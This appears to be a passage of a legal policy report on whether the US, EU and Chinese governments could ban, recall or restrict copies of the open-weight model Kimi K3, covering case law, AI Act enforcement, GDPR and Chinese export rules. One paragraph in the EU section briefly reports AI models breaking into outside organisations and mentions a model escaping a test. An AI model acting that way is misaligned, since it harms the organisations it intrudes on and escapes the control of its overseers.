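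Owners may also not know what they have. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), a man's rifle could fire automatically, which legally made it a machine gun, but he said it had never done so while he had it. The Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors had to prove he knew it could fire automatically, partly because so many Americans innocently own guns. Judges would probably read the same requirement into a ban on K3, unless Congress clearly ruled it out. Copying the British rule, which makes the owner prove his ignorance, would be a mistake in the United States, because the Court said in 2002 that making defendants prove their speech was lawful raised serious constitutional difficulties.

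### Copies that people already have

Congress could exempt existing copies, as it did for machine guns in 1986. It banned civilians from possessing new ones, but anyone who lawfully had a registered gun by 19 May that year could keep it, or sell it with federal approval. The exemption worked because the guns had serial numbers and the government had kept a register since 1934. Nobody has a register of K3's copies, each copy can produce another identical one, and an owner could change the date on a new file to make it look old. An exemption for old copies would therefore protect almost every new one too, unless owners had to register theirs before a deadline.

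The other option is to make everyone get rid of the item. In December 2018 the federal firearms bureau decided that bump stocks, attachments that let a semi-automatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun, legally counted as machine guns. It gave owners 90 days to destroy or surrender them without compensation. One owner, Michael Cargill, surrendered two and sued. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in his favor because a rifle with a bump stock did not meet Congress's definition of a machine gun. The case concerned the bureau's power, so Congress could still ban bump stocks itself. An agency that stretched an old statute to cover K3 on home computers would also risk losing in court.

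Owners of K3 would need little time to comply with a ban on possession, because deleting a file takes seconds. For comparison, Britain's ban on possessing some pornographic images began on 6 November, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Criminalises Possession of Certain Porn Images Today* (2026). That was three weeks after the Ministry of Justice published its guide to the new pornography offences, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), on 16 October.

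Owners might also seek compensation, since the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes. The government's best precedent is from 1887, when the Supreme Court refused to compensate a Kansas brewer after the state banned alcohol and his brewery lost most of its value. Bump-stock owners lost a compensation claim in 2021 because the court found that the law already banned machine guns when they bought the devices, but no law banned K3 when people downloaded it. A private person could claim very little for a free file. A business that had spent $2 million fine-tuning K3 would have a more serious claim, and Congress might avoid years of litigation by giving such businesses a year to switch.

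### One person with a renamed copy

Suppose Congress bans possession of K3 and its derivatives, and a US resident keeps his copy after the deadline. He has compressed the weights himself, named the file "recipes-v2", and stored it on a workstation with enough memory to run it.

The model runs offline, so the police have no obvious way to find out. They learned of Anderegg's home model only after images had left his house. According to the government, he sent some to a minor on Instagram and explained how he had made them. Instagram's owner, Meta, reported the messages to a national tip line, as federal law requires, and investigators traced the account to him. No such duty or tip line exists for model weights. The Ohio man might give himself away by boasting online, or a former friend might report him. If he kept a backup with a cloud company, the company might find it. Bloomberg Law's *Dropbox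 Fine Print Consent Dooms Child Porn Conviction Challenge* (2026) notes that courts disagree about whether customers consent to such searches by accepting the terms of service.

To get a warrant to search the Ohio man's house, the police would have to show a judge probable cause to believe that he had committed a crime and that the evidence was on his devices. In a trafficking case summarised in the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *7th Circuit Cases for May and June* (2026), the court accepted a warrant for a man's devices because he had met an alleged victim on a dating app and created her profile on an escort website. A Hugging Face record showing that the Ohio man downloaded K3 in July 2026 would be much weaker evidence, because the download was legal and he might have deleted the file before the deadline. A statement from someone who had recently seen the model running would probably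 be enough.

Once the police had the disk, an examiner could probably identify the file by comparing its structure and weights with Moonshot's originals, even though the man had compressed and renamed it. The laboratory would need its own copy of K3, so the law would have to exempt investigators, as the British Act does. Encryption could be a bigger obstacle than compression. American courts disagree about whether the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination prevents a judge from making a suspect unlock a device.

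Finally, prosecutors would have to prove that he knew what the file was. The new name would help their case if they could show that he chose it to hide the model. If he had downloaded the file from a stranger under the name "recipes-v2", he would have a good defence.

### Companies and individuals

Few police forces would make the effort to investigate someone who uses K3 only to plan meals. They would more often find the model while investigating something else, such as a hacking case, and add a possession charge. This would help prosecutors convict someone who had a dangerous model ready, even if they couldn't prove an attack. But it would not prevent the attack, and a criminal who already risks prison for hacking is unlikely to delete K3 because possessing it is also an offence.

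Most companies, by contrast, would comply without being searched. DoorDash gave Congress a count of its Chinese models, so its lawyers would know roughly what to remove. A business also has employees who might report it, customers who ask questions, and insurers who will not cover a crime.

Congress could get nearly all the effect of a ban on possession or use by banning only commercial use. The narrower law would not cover people who use a model privately at home, but the police would rarely find them anyway, and the government would not have to defend the law against a challenge based on *Stanley v. Georgia*.

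## European Union law

European Union law also focuses on companies rather than private users. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI mostly as a product. It puts duties on businesses that supply AI in the EU or use it at work, and hardly affects private use. It also lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, ask a developer to recall a model, a power that no American agency clearly has.

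### Placing a model on the market

The Act has separate rules for AI systems, such as chatbots or hiring tools, and for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and form part of many systems. Kimi K3 is a general-purpose model. The duties for such a model begin when a provider places it on the market, which *Article 3* of the Act defines as first supplying it for distribution or use in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge. The Act's preamble lists direct download as one way of doing this.

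Moonshot publishes K3's weights for free but sells online access to the model, so its upload was almost certainly commercial. A hobbyist who posts a compressed copy for free probably isn't acting commercially. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Act also applies to providers in third countries, so Moonshot isn't exempt because it is based in China.

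Article 53 requires every provider to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. A provider outside the EU also needs an EU representative, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

Open-source developers don't have to supply the documentation, inform downstream companies or appoint a representative, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. Many open-weight models don't meet these conditions. The trade news site PPC Land reports that under the Commission's guidelines a developer loses the exemption if it charges for commercial use.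 K3 would probably not qualify because its licence requires large hosts to sign a separate agreement. The licence for DeepSeek's R1 has no such condition.

### The 10^25 presumption

The relief also doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those that match or exceed the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. Some paperwork is unnecessary when anyone can inspect the published file, but these models are excluded because publication doesn't make them less able to help with a cyberattack and makes mistakes harder to correct.

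The Act presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold in 4E091. By the usual rule of thumb, K3 would reach that figure after about 16 trillion tokens. If Moonshot used 15.5 trillion tokens, as it did for K2, training K3 would have taken about 9.7 × 10^24 operations, 3 per cent below the threshold. But the Act also counts later fine-tuning and the computing used to generate synthetic training data, so K3 is very probably above the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities.

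A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model meets the threshold, though it may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. Unless the Commission accepts that argument, the provider must test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Protection from theft makes little sense for weights that anyone can download, and the duty to reduce risks makes sense mostly before the upload.

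### The power to recall a model

These duties began on 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, six days after Moonshot released K3's weights. K3 had no grace period. Models already on the market in August 2025, such as Moonshot's K2, generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers of increasing severity held by the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on AI models. The Office can demand documents, then evaluate the model, then request measures. For an evaluation, it can ask for the weights and the same access that the developer's own employees have, under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The Office could download the weights of Moonshot's K3 itself, but it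 would still need Moonshot's help to see the training data and internal tests.

Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". It can ask for risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The clause on recall has no such condition and requires only that the request be "necessary and appropriate". A provider could still argue in court that a recall was disproportionate.

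The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make binding any promises the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to €15 million or, if its worldwide annual turnover exceeds €500 million, up to 3 per cent of that turnover. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. In urgent cases, it can act sooner and keep a model off the market on initial evidence of a breach.

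So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. It calls informal compliance talks its "first tool of choice" (*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies worldwide received them (MLex, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The Commission did not name the recipients (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026), so outsiders cannot tell whether Moonshot was among them.

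When a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October the Commission confirmed that it had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after their models broke into outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the two companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test before it is placed on the market. K3 would not raise that problem. By early December the Commission had not announced a withdrawal or recall of any model.

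### Recalling a file that people have copied

The Act defines recall only for AI systems, as returning a system to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use. It defines withdrawal as preventing a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Legislators did not change either definition when they amended the Act in July 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*. If the same meanings apply to models, withdrawing K3 is at least partly possible. A recall seems much less feasible, because a user who sends the weights back to Moonshot can keep an identical copy, and Moonshot has no way to disable it.

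| Party | What the Commission could request under Article 93 | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Delete its download page, stop serving European customers, warn users | Every copy that others have made |
| A platform that stores mirrors | Nothing, because it is not K3's provider | The mirrors, unless the platform chose to remove them |
| A business that builds on K3 | Nothing, unless its changes make it a provider | Its own copy |
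| A private person with a copy | Nothing | The copy |

Moonshot might comply to keep its European customers. If the company refused, the Commission could fine it. Collecting the fine would be difficult if Moonshot had no assets in Europe, since a Chinese court is unlikely to help.

National authorities might then turn to the platforms, which they can order to remove illegal content within the limits of the Digital Services Act. But a request under Article 93 is addressed to the provider, and that request alone probably would not make someone else's copy of K3 illegal. The Commission would have a stronger legal basis if legislators extended its Article 93 power to hosts.

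### When a modifier becomes the provider

A company that changes a model becomes its provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission assumes a change has this effect if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original model.

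If Moonshot trained K3 with 1.5 × 10^25 operations, the threshold for taking on a provider's duties would be 5 × 10^24. A European business that fine-tuned the model on a billion tokens would use about 6.2 × 10^20 operations, or one eight-thousandth of the threshold, so it would owe none of those duties for the model.

If the business neither knows nor can estimate the original figure, the threshold becomes a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 for any other model, according to the law firm Freshfields. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, an H100 processor would need about 2.3 million hours to reach the higher figure, which would cost around $4.6 million at the $2 an hour Hyperstack charged. Reaching the lower figure would cost about $46,000.

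A developer that doesn't disclose how much compute it used to train a model can therefore create work for customers who modify it. If a model took 3 × 10^24 operations to train, a company that knows this figure becomes the provider when its modification uses 10^24 operations. If the company doesn't know the figure, the threshold is 3.3 × 10^22, which is 30 times lower.

Few businesses will reach any of these thresholds, but Anysphere probably did. If the Moonshot base accounted for about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2, Anysphere used about three times as much computing as the base required, or about nine times the threshold. If it offers Composer 2 in the EU, it is probably a provider there. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such a company generally only has to document its modification.

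The amount of computing is convenient to use as a threshold because it is a single number, but it is a poor measure of danger. Someone can remove a model's safeguards with far less computing than the threshold, which makes the model far more useful to criminals. The Commission calls the one-third figure indicative, so it could still argue that removing safeguards significantly changes a model's systemic risk. It would then have to explain why the modifier should have expected this.

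The original developer normally remains responsible for the model when another company builds it into a product. PPC Land reports an exception for developers that expressly exclude the EU market. If Moonshot excluded the EU in its next licence, a European company that ignored the exclusion and sold a product built on the model could become responsible for the provider's duties without having the training records needed to fulfil them.

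### Businesses and national authorities

A business that only uses K3 at work is a "deployer". Article 93 does not let the Commission order a deployer to delete anything. A deployer's duties depend on the system and its purpose. For example, a company that used K3 to rank job applicants would have to follow the rules for high-risk systems, which legislators have postponed to December 2027. Someone who uses K3 privately is not a deployer.

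National authorities can require companies to withdraw or recall dangerous AI systems, and the Act's definition of recall works reasonably well for these systems. A French authority could order a vendor to disable a hiring tool built on K3, but the vendor could keep the weights and use them for something else. The AI Office would instead supervise Moonshot's own chatbot, because it supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

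By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

### The ban on nudification apps

Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

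The ban covers a provider that markets a system for this purpose. It also covers a provider whose system foreseeably and repeatedly produces such material, if the provider has not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to make the material, so someone who uses a poorly protected image generator to draw landscapes does not break it.

The preamble to the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training a model to refuse, and filtering requests and results. The first two change the weights, so every copy of an open model initially includes them. Filters usually run in separate software, which a user with the weights can leave out. A developer that publishes an image model therefore has to rely mostly on training.

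According to the preamble, safeguards should withstand foreseeable circumvention "without significant technical modification", and corrections should be reasonable given how the provider released the system, for example as open source. This probably means a developer could publish a repaired version without having to retrieve the old one. It is less clear whether cheap fine-tuning counts as a significant modification. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

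The ban is written for AI systems, so a developer that releases only model weights might argue that it has supplied just a component. The mention of open-source releases suggests that legislators did not want that argument always to succeed. Unlike Britain's new offence, the EU ban does not make it illegal to possess a model. The Act also does not cover a private person who uses one at home, although making or sharing the images may be a crime under national law.

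### Exports from the EU

The EU's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 is the counterpart of the EAR, the American export rules. A company needs permission to send a listed item out of the EU, and putting listed software online for people outside the EU counts as an export. The list has no entry for the weights of general-purpose models.

Even if legislators added model weights to the EU's list of controlled dual-use items, the list's general notes exempt software and technology "in the public domain", which means available without restrictions on further dissemination. The wording is almost the same as in the American exclusion for published software, because both come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among exporting countries. The EU text adds that copyright restrictions do not take an item out of the public domain. That would help a developer whose licence sets conditions on use, but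 perhaps not one whose licence forbids sharing.

The European exemption covers all public-domain encryption software, without the American conditions on source code. However, it is only part of the notes to the control list and, unlike the American exclusion, does not take an item outside the export rules altogether. Article 4 of the Dual-Use Regulation lets national authorities require a licence for unlisted items that may be intended for weapons of mass destruction or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. On a plain reading, the public-domain exemption doesn't limit that power.

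A German authority could therefore try to stop a company from sending K3 to a missile programme, even though the US Commerce Department could not do the same by letter. Such an order would achieve very little, because the programme could download K3 from China.

### DeepSeek's app and its weights

European regulators first acted against a Chinese open-weight developer under privacy law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers almost any handling of information about identifiable people and lets national authorities restrict or stop that handling.

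On 28 January 2025, eight days after DeepSeek released R1, Italy's data protection authority asked the company what personal data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

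Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, objected that DeepSeek sent German users' data to China without adequate protection. In May 2025 she asked the company to fix this or withdraw its app. It did neither, so on 27 June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act. Her report was a notice rather than an order, so the two companies had to decide whether to remove the app.

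Neither action applied to R1's weights, because running them on a computer in the EU sends no data to DeepSeek. The app stores also gave regulators a convenient place to intervene, which they would not have had with copies of the weights stored on thousands of disks.

### Models trained on unlawful data

Privacy law could apply to model weights if they contain personal data. Models sometimes memorise their training text, and in 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got the early language model GPT-2 to reproduce people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. Hamburg's data protection authority nevertheless argued in 2024 that a language model does not store personal data, because its weights hold only statistical relationships between fragments of words.

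The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, took a more cautious view in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024. It advised authorities to decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. Under the opinion, a model qualifies only if the chance of extracting those data from it, directly or through queries, is insignificant.

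The Board then considered models that a developer trained unlawfully on personal data. If the finished model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the earlier breach does not make later use unlawful. If the model still contains personal data and another company deploys it, that company should check whether the developer broke the law, in as much depth as the risk warrants. An authority can fine the developer or restrict its processing. If milder measures would not be enough, it can order the developer to erase the training data or even the model.

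An erasure order against Moonshot would have the same weakness as a recall. But the GDPR, unlike Article 93, isn't limited to the provider. Storing personal data counts as processing, so if K3's weights contain such data, a German company that has K3 on its disk is processing personal data and needs its own legal basis, wherever it got the file. An authority could in principle order that company to stop using its copy or to delete it. None of the American tools applies so directly to an unused copy on a company's disk.

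The authority would first have to show that people could realistically extract personal data from K3. Because the order must be proportionate, it would also have to explain why filtering the model's answers would not be enough. Proof about the original would not automatically cover a compressed or fine-tuned version, which might have lost some of what K3 had memorised. The GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activity, so the order would not bind a private individual who kept K3 at home for personal use.

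## Chinese law

Because Moonshot AI is based in Beijing, China's government, unlike the US and EU governments, can stop the company from publishing its next model. The Ministry of Commerce runs the export rules, which cover what leaves the country. Separate internet rules, run mainly by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), cover what companies offer the public in China. So far, officials have been much stricter about what chatbots may tell users in China than about who downloads Chinese weights abroad.

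### The export rules

The Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, covers military, nuclear and dual-use items. It also lets the government control anything else for up to two years at a time. The dual-use list has no entry for the weights of general-purpose models.

Most civilian technology comes under older regulations on technology imports and exports, which took effect in 2002. They sort technologies into prohibited, restricted and free, and the commerce and science ministries list the first two groups in a catalogue. To export a restricted technology, a company applies for a letter of intent, which the Ministry of Commerce has 30 working days to consider. The company may not negotiate seriously with the foreign buyer until it has the letter. Once they have signed a contract, the company applies again for the export licence. This procedure works for the sale of a factory process,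 but not for posting weights for anyone to download, because the developer has no buyer or contract.

The best-known use of the catalogue concerned TikTok. On 28 August 2020, two weeks after President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell the app's American business, the ministries added technology for "personalised information push services based on data analysis" to the restricted list, a description that fits TikTok's recommendation algorithm. ByteDance then needed Beijing's permission to sell the algorithm abroad, and it promised to comply. The sale fell through, and when a joint venture took over the American business in January 2026, ByteDance licensed the algorithm to it instead of selling it.

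The listing gave Beijing a veto because the algorithm was secret and ByteDance held the only copies. It would have done nothing about an algorithm that ByteDance had already posted online.

Later editions of the catalogue made no changes concerning language models. The July 2025 revision added battery technology, according to the translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025).

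### Talks about closing the weights

In May 2026 a group of Chinese legal experts proposed regulating open-source AI in three tiers, according to a summary in a journal of the Supreme People's Court. Developers of basic tools would only file some information, more advanced technology would go through a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would stay unpublished or inside China.

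Reuters reported in July that Chinese officials were considering limits on overseas access to the country's top AI models (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). The story relied on three unnamed people, who described meetings over the previous month between the Ministry of Commerce and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. Two of them said that the talks covered both open and closed models, and that any limits might apply only to future models. One said officials had also discussed treating leaks and theft of AI technology as national security offences. *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (Chatham House, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report of similar talks about whether foreigners should be able to download the companies' weights.

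Moonshot released K3's weights less than three weeks after the Reuters story. Ten days before the release, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that "we must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some observers took this as a promise not to restrict open weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable, and concludes that the government had not yet decided how to balance openness with security and control. Since Beijing could have stopped K3's release, by legal or other means, he infers that officials did not think it too risky.

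The Chinese government had reasons to like open releases, which put Chinese technology into foreign companies' products, attract investors and undercut expensive American models. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for a commission of the US Congress, warns that American developers could lose both the global user base and the power to set technical standards. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* says the Chinese government played a substantial role in the success of open models, but that its support is not guaranteed to last.

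Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would end it. Anyone trying to reach large numbers of people online in China has to pass several layers of identity checks and surveillance, whether or not they use a model. He thinks a model that could seriously threaten Chinese computer systems would be more likely to end it.

### The October draft

On 16 October the two ministries published a draft that would put large AI models in the catalogue for the first time. The Ministry of Commerce's Announcement No. 48 (2026) proposes to add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Under the limits reported by Rong (2026), in the magazine Nanfengchuang, the core technology of a large model would be restricted if it met any one of three conditions:

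- its training took at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or weights;
- it ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

The first figure comes from 4E091, the Biden administration's short-lived control on American weights. K3 may well fall below it but, with 2.8 trillion weights, easily exceeds the second. A count of weights is a crude measure, because a developer could stay under the limit by building a model with 1.9 trillion. The third condition would catch many such models, such as DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights but ranks in the top ten. However, rankings differ between testers and change within weeks, so a developer might not know whether its model was covered when it wanted to publish.

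The draft would also control some models because of their training data, whatever their size. It would restrict models trained on China's "important data" and then offered as a service. It would prohibit their export altogether if the training used "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law. It would also prohibit the export of AI technology for generating malicious code.

None of this would apply to K3, because the draft excludes technology that has entered the public domain "through open-sourcing, the publication of academic papers and other means". Rong applies this exclusion to K3 by name, even though K3's licence requires large hosts to sign a separate agreement. If that reading is right, the Chinese exclusion is more generous than the EU's relief for open-source developers, which K3 probably does not qualify for.

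China's 2002 technology export regulations have no general exclusion for technology that is already public, so whether they cover published weights depends on their wording. In October 2025, the Ministry of Commerce issued stricter rules for rare-earth technology, which exempted what was already public but threatened to punish anyone who published controlled technology without a licence. It suspended those rules a month later, during a trade truce with Washington. The threat of punishment avoided a gap in American export rules, which let a developer free its own software from control by posting it.

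For AI, the ministry chose to treat a new open release as an export but to license it almost automatically. A spokesman explained how the rules would apply to the different ways Chinese companies supply models abroad, and CCTV News (2026) published the answers in full.

| What a Chinese developer does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Leaves up weights it has already published | Outside the rules |
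| Publishes new weights | An export, with a nearly automatic licence |
| Sells access online, through an app or an API | Not an export of the model |
| Installs it on the company's own cloud abroad | An export; an automatic licence may be available |
| Installs unpublished weights on a foreign customer's servers | An export that needs a licence |

Like the traditional American position, this depends on whether the technology itself crosses the border.

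A derivative of K3 could need a licence even though K3 does not. If a company in Shenzhen fine-tuned K3 in private and wanted to send the result to a customer in Singapore, the new version would probably be restricted, because it would be unpublished and still have 2.8 trillion weights. Compressing it would not avoid the restriction, because compression barely reduces the number of weights. A distilled model with 200 billion weights would not be restricted unless it ranked in the top ten or met one of the other tests. If an American company fine-tuned a public copy in America, the result would not be an export from China.

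### Registration since October

The announcement's registration requirement took effect immediately. Until the final catalogue replaces the draft, a company must register with the Ministry of Commerce before it exports any of the listed technologies. The requirement covers sales, licences for use abroad and foreign takeovers of the technology's owner, including deals already under way. The company must decide for itself whether the rule applies, and if it does, name the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price.

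DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, were apparently the first to register. On 22 October, six days after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, wrote that both had registered and had then completed open releases and licensing abroad. The account was trying to calm fears of a Chinese "AI ban", so it had a strong reason to choose cases that went smoothly, but two completed releases are still decent evidence that the ministry was not using registration to stop publication. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) adds that people outside China were already using DeepSeek's models, so registration did not open a market that had been closed.

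Comments on the draft were due by 15 November, and the final version could differ. There is some reason to doubt that the licence would be "nearly automatic", because once publication legally counts as an export, officials can delay or refuse a particular release without a new law. A model good enough at hacking might also fall under the prohibition on malicious-code technology, for which no licence is available.

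The Chinese government has other ways to pressure a developer. Manus, a Chinese-founded start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. In April 2026 China's planning agency ordered the companies to undo the deal, and in August Manus announced that it was independent again. If the government can undo an acquisition by a company as large as Meta, it can presumably persuade Moonshot not to publish its model weights.

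### Filing a public service

China's rules on the use of models within the country mainly regulate services rather than model files. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to companies that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Providers must keep out content that, among other things, incites people to overthrow the socialist system. They must also pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before launching a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Officials interpret this category broadly enough to include ordinary chatbots.

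Under technical guidance from February 2024, reviewers check at least 4,000 random items of training data by hand, and 96 per cent must be acceptable. The developer also keeps a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of sampled answers must pass. The model must refuse 95 per cent of a separate set of questions that it should not answer, without refusing too many harmless ones.

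By the end of 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had accepted filings for more than 700 services, up from 302 a year earlier. Companies that only build an app on a filed model register with a local office through a simpler process.

The Measures exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A bank in Shanghai can therefore run K3 for its own analysts without filing. If it uses the same model in a customer chatbot, it must file with the CAC.

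According to *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026), an opinion of the Supreme People's Court makes the provider of a software model liable for harm only if it was at fault, though providers of more autonomous systems owe a higher duty of care. This is much milder than the reported version of the liability order that the White House considered for American hosts.

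### Foreign models and blocked repositories

The Measures let the CAC ask other agencies to block a foreign chatbot offered in China that doesn't comply with them, though OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services there anyway. Foreign weights face a different obstacle, because the 2024 guidance told providers that build on someone else's model to use one already filed with the authorities, which in practice meant a Chinese one. Apple, for example, turned to Alibaba for the AI features on iPhones sold in China.

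Hugging Face has been unreachable from mainland China without special software since around September 2023, and the government has not explained why. Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek all publish on the site, even though most people in China cannot open it.

Chinese users mostly download from domestic platforms instead, especially Alibaba's ModelScope. These platforms also carry foreign models, including versions of Meta's Llama, and volunteers run mirrors of Hugging Face. So the block on Hugging Face affects where people get weights more than whether they can get them. It also makes companies in China the main sources, and they would remove a file quickly if an official asked.

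Somebody who gets around the block may break a different law. Rules from the 1990s require people to use state-approved channels for international connections, with fines of up to 15,000 yuan (about $2,000). The offence is making the unapproved connection, so copying the same model from a colleague's disk would not be an offence under these rules.

### Private use

No Chinese law seems to make it an offence merely to possess model weights, foreign or domestic. The 2023 Measures regulate providers, and a person who runs Llama at home only for personal use is not a provider. The ordinary criminal law covers using a model to produce illegal material.

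Chinese institutions use foreign weights. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early Llama model to gather and process intelligence, although Meta's licence forbade military use. The number of private individuals who use foreign weights is unknown, but hardware costs probably keep it small for the largest models.

The national legislature could make it an offence to possess model weights. China already punishes people, in serious cases, for keeping books and recordings that promote terrorism or extremism.

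### The amended Cybersecurity Law

China still has no general AI statute. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, added its first article on AI. The article commits the state to supporting research, training data and computing infrastructure, and to improving ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. It is a statement of policy and places no new duties on someone with a copy of K3. The amendments also raised the maximum fine for serious breaches of the law to 10 million yuan.

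### Copies at home and abroad

The table compares what each government could do about existing copies of K3 under the rules now in force.

| Where the copy is | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a public download page at home | Stays up, unless Commerce bans the transaction or Congress acts | Stays up, unless some other law makes the file illegal | Officials could have it removed quickly |
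| Behind a public service at home | Allowed | Allowed, with duties that depend on the use | Needs a filing |
| On a company's own disk | Allowed outside restricted government work | Allowed, though a privacy authority could in some cases order deletion | Allowed for internal use |
| On a private person's disk | Allowed | Allowed | Apparently allowed |
| Abroad | Little power, except over Americans | Little power, except over companies that supply the EU | Little power, except over Chinese companies |

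China's advantage in restricting model weights at home comes more from its general legal system than from its AI rules. Chinese courts cannot strike down a national statute as unconstitutional, so a ban on K3 could not be challenged there as it could under the First Amendment. Police can also approve their own search warrants without a judge. But they would still need a reason to search a particular computer, and a renamed file on a machine that is never online would be nearly as hard to find in China as in the United States.

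Beijing lacks that advantage abroad. It could order Moonshot to take down its own Hugging Face page, refuse new agreements with American hosts and stop publishing updates, but copies hosted by others would stay up.
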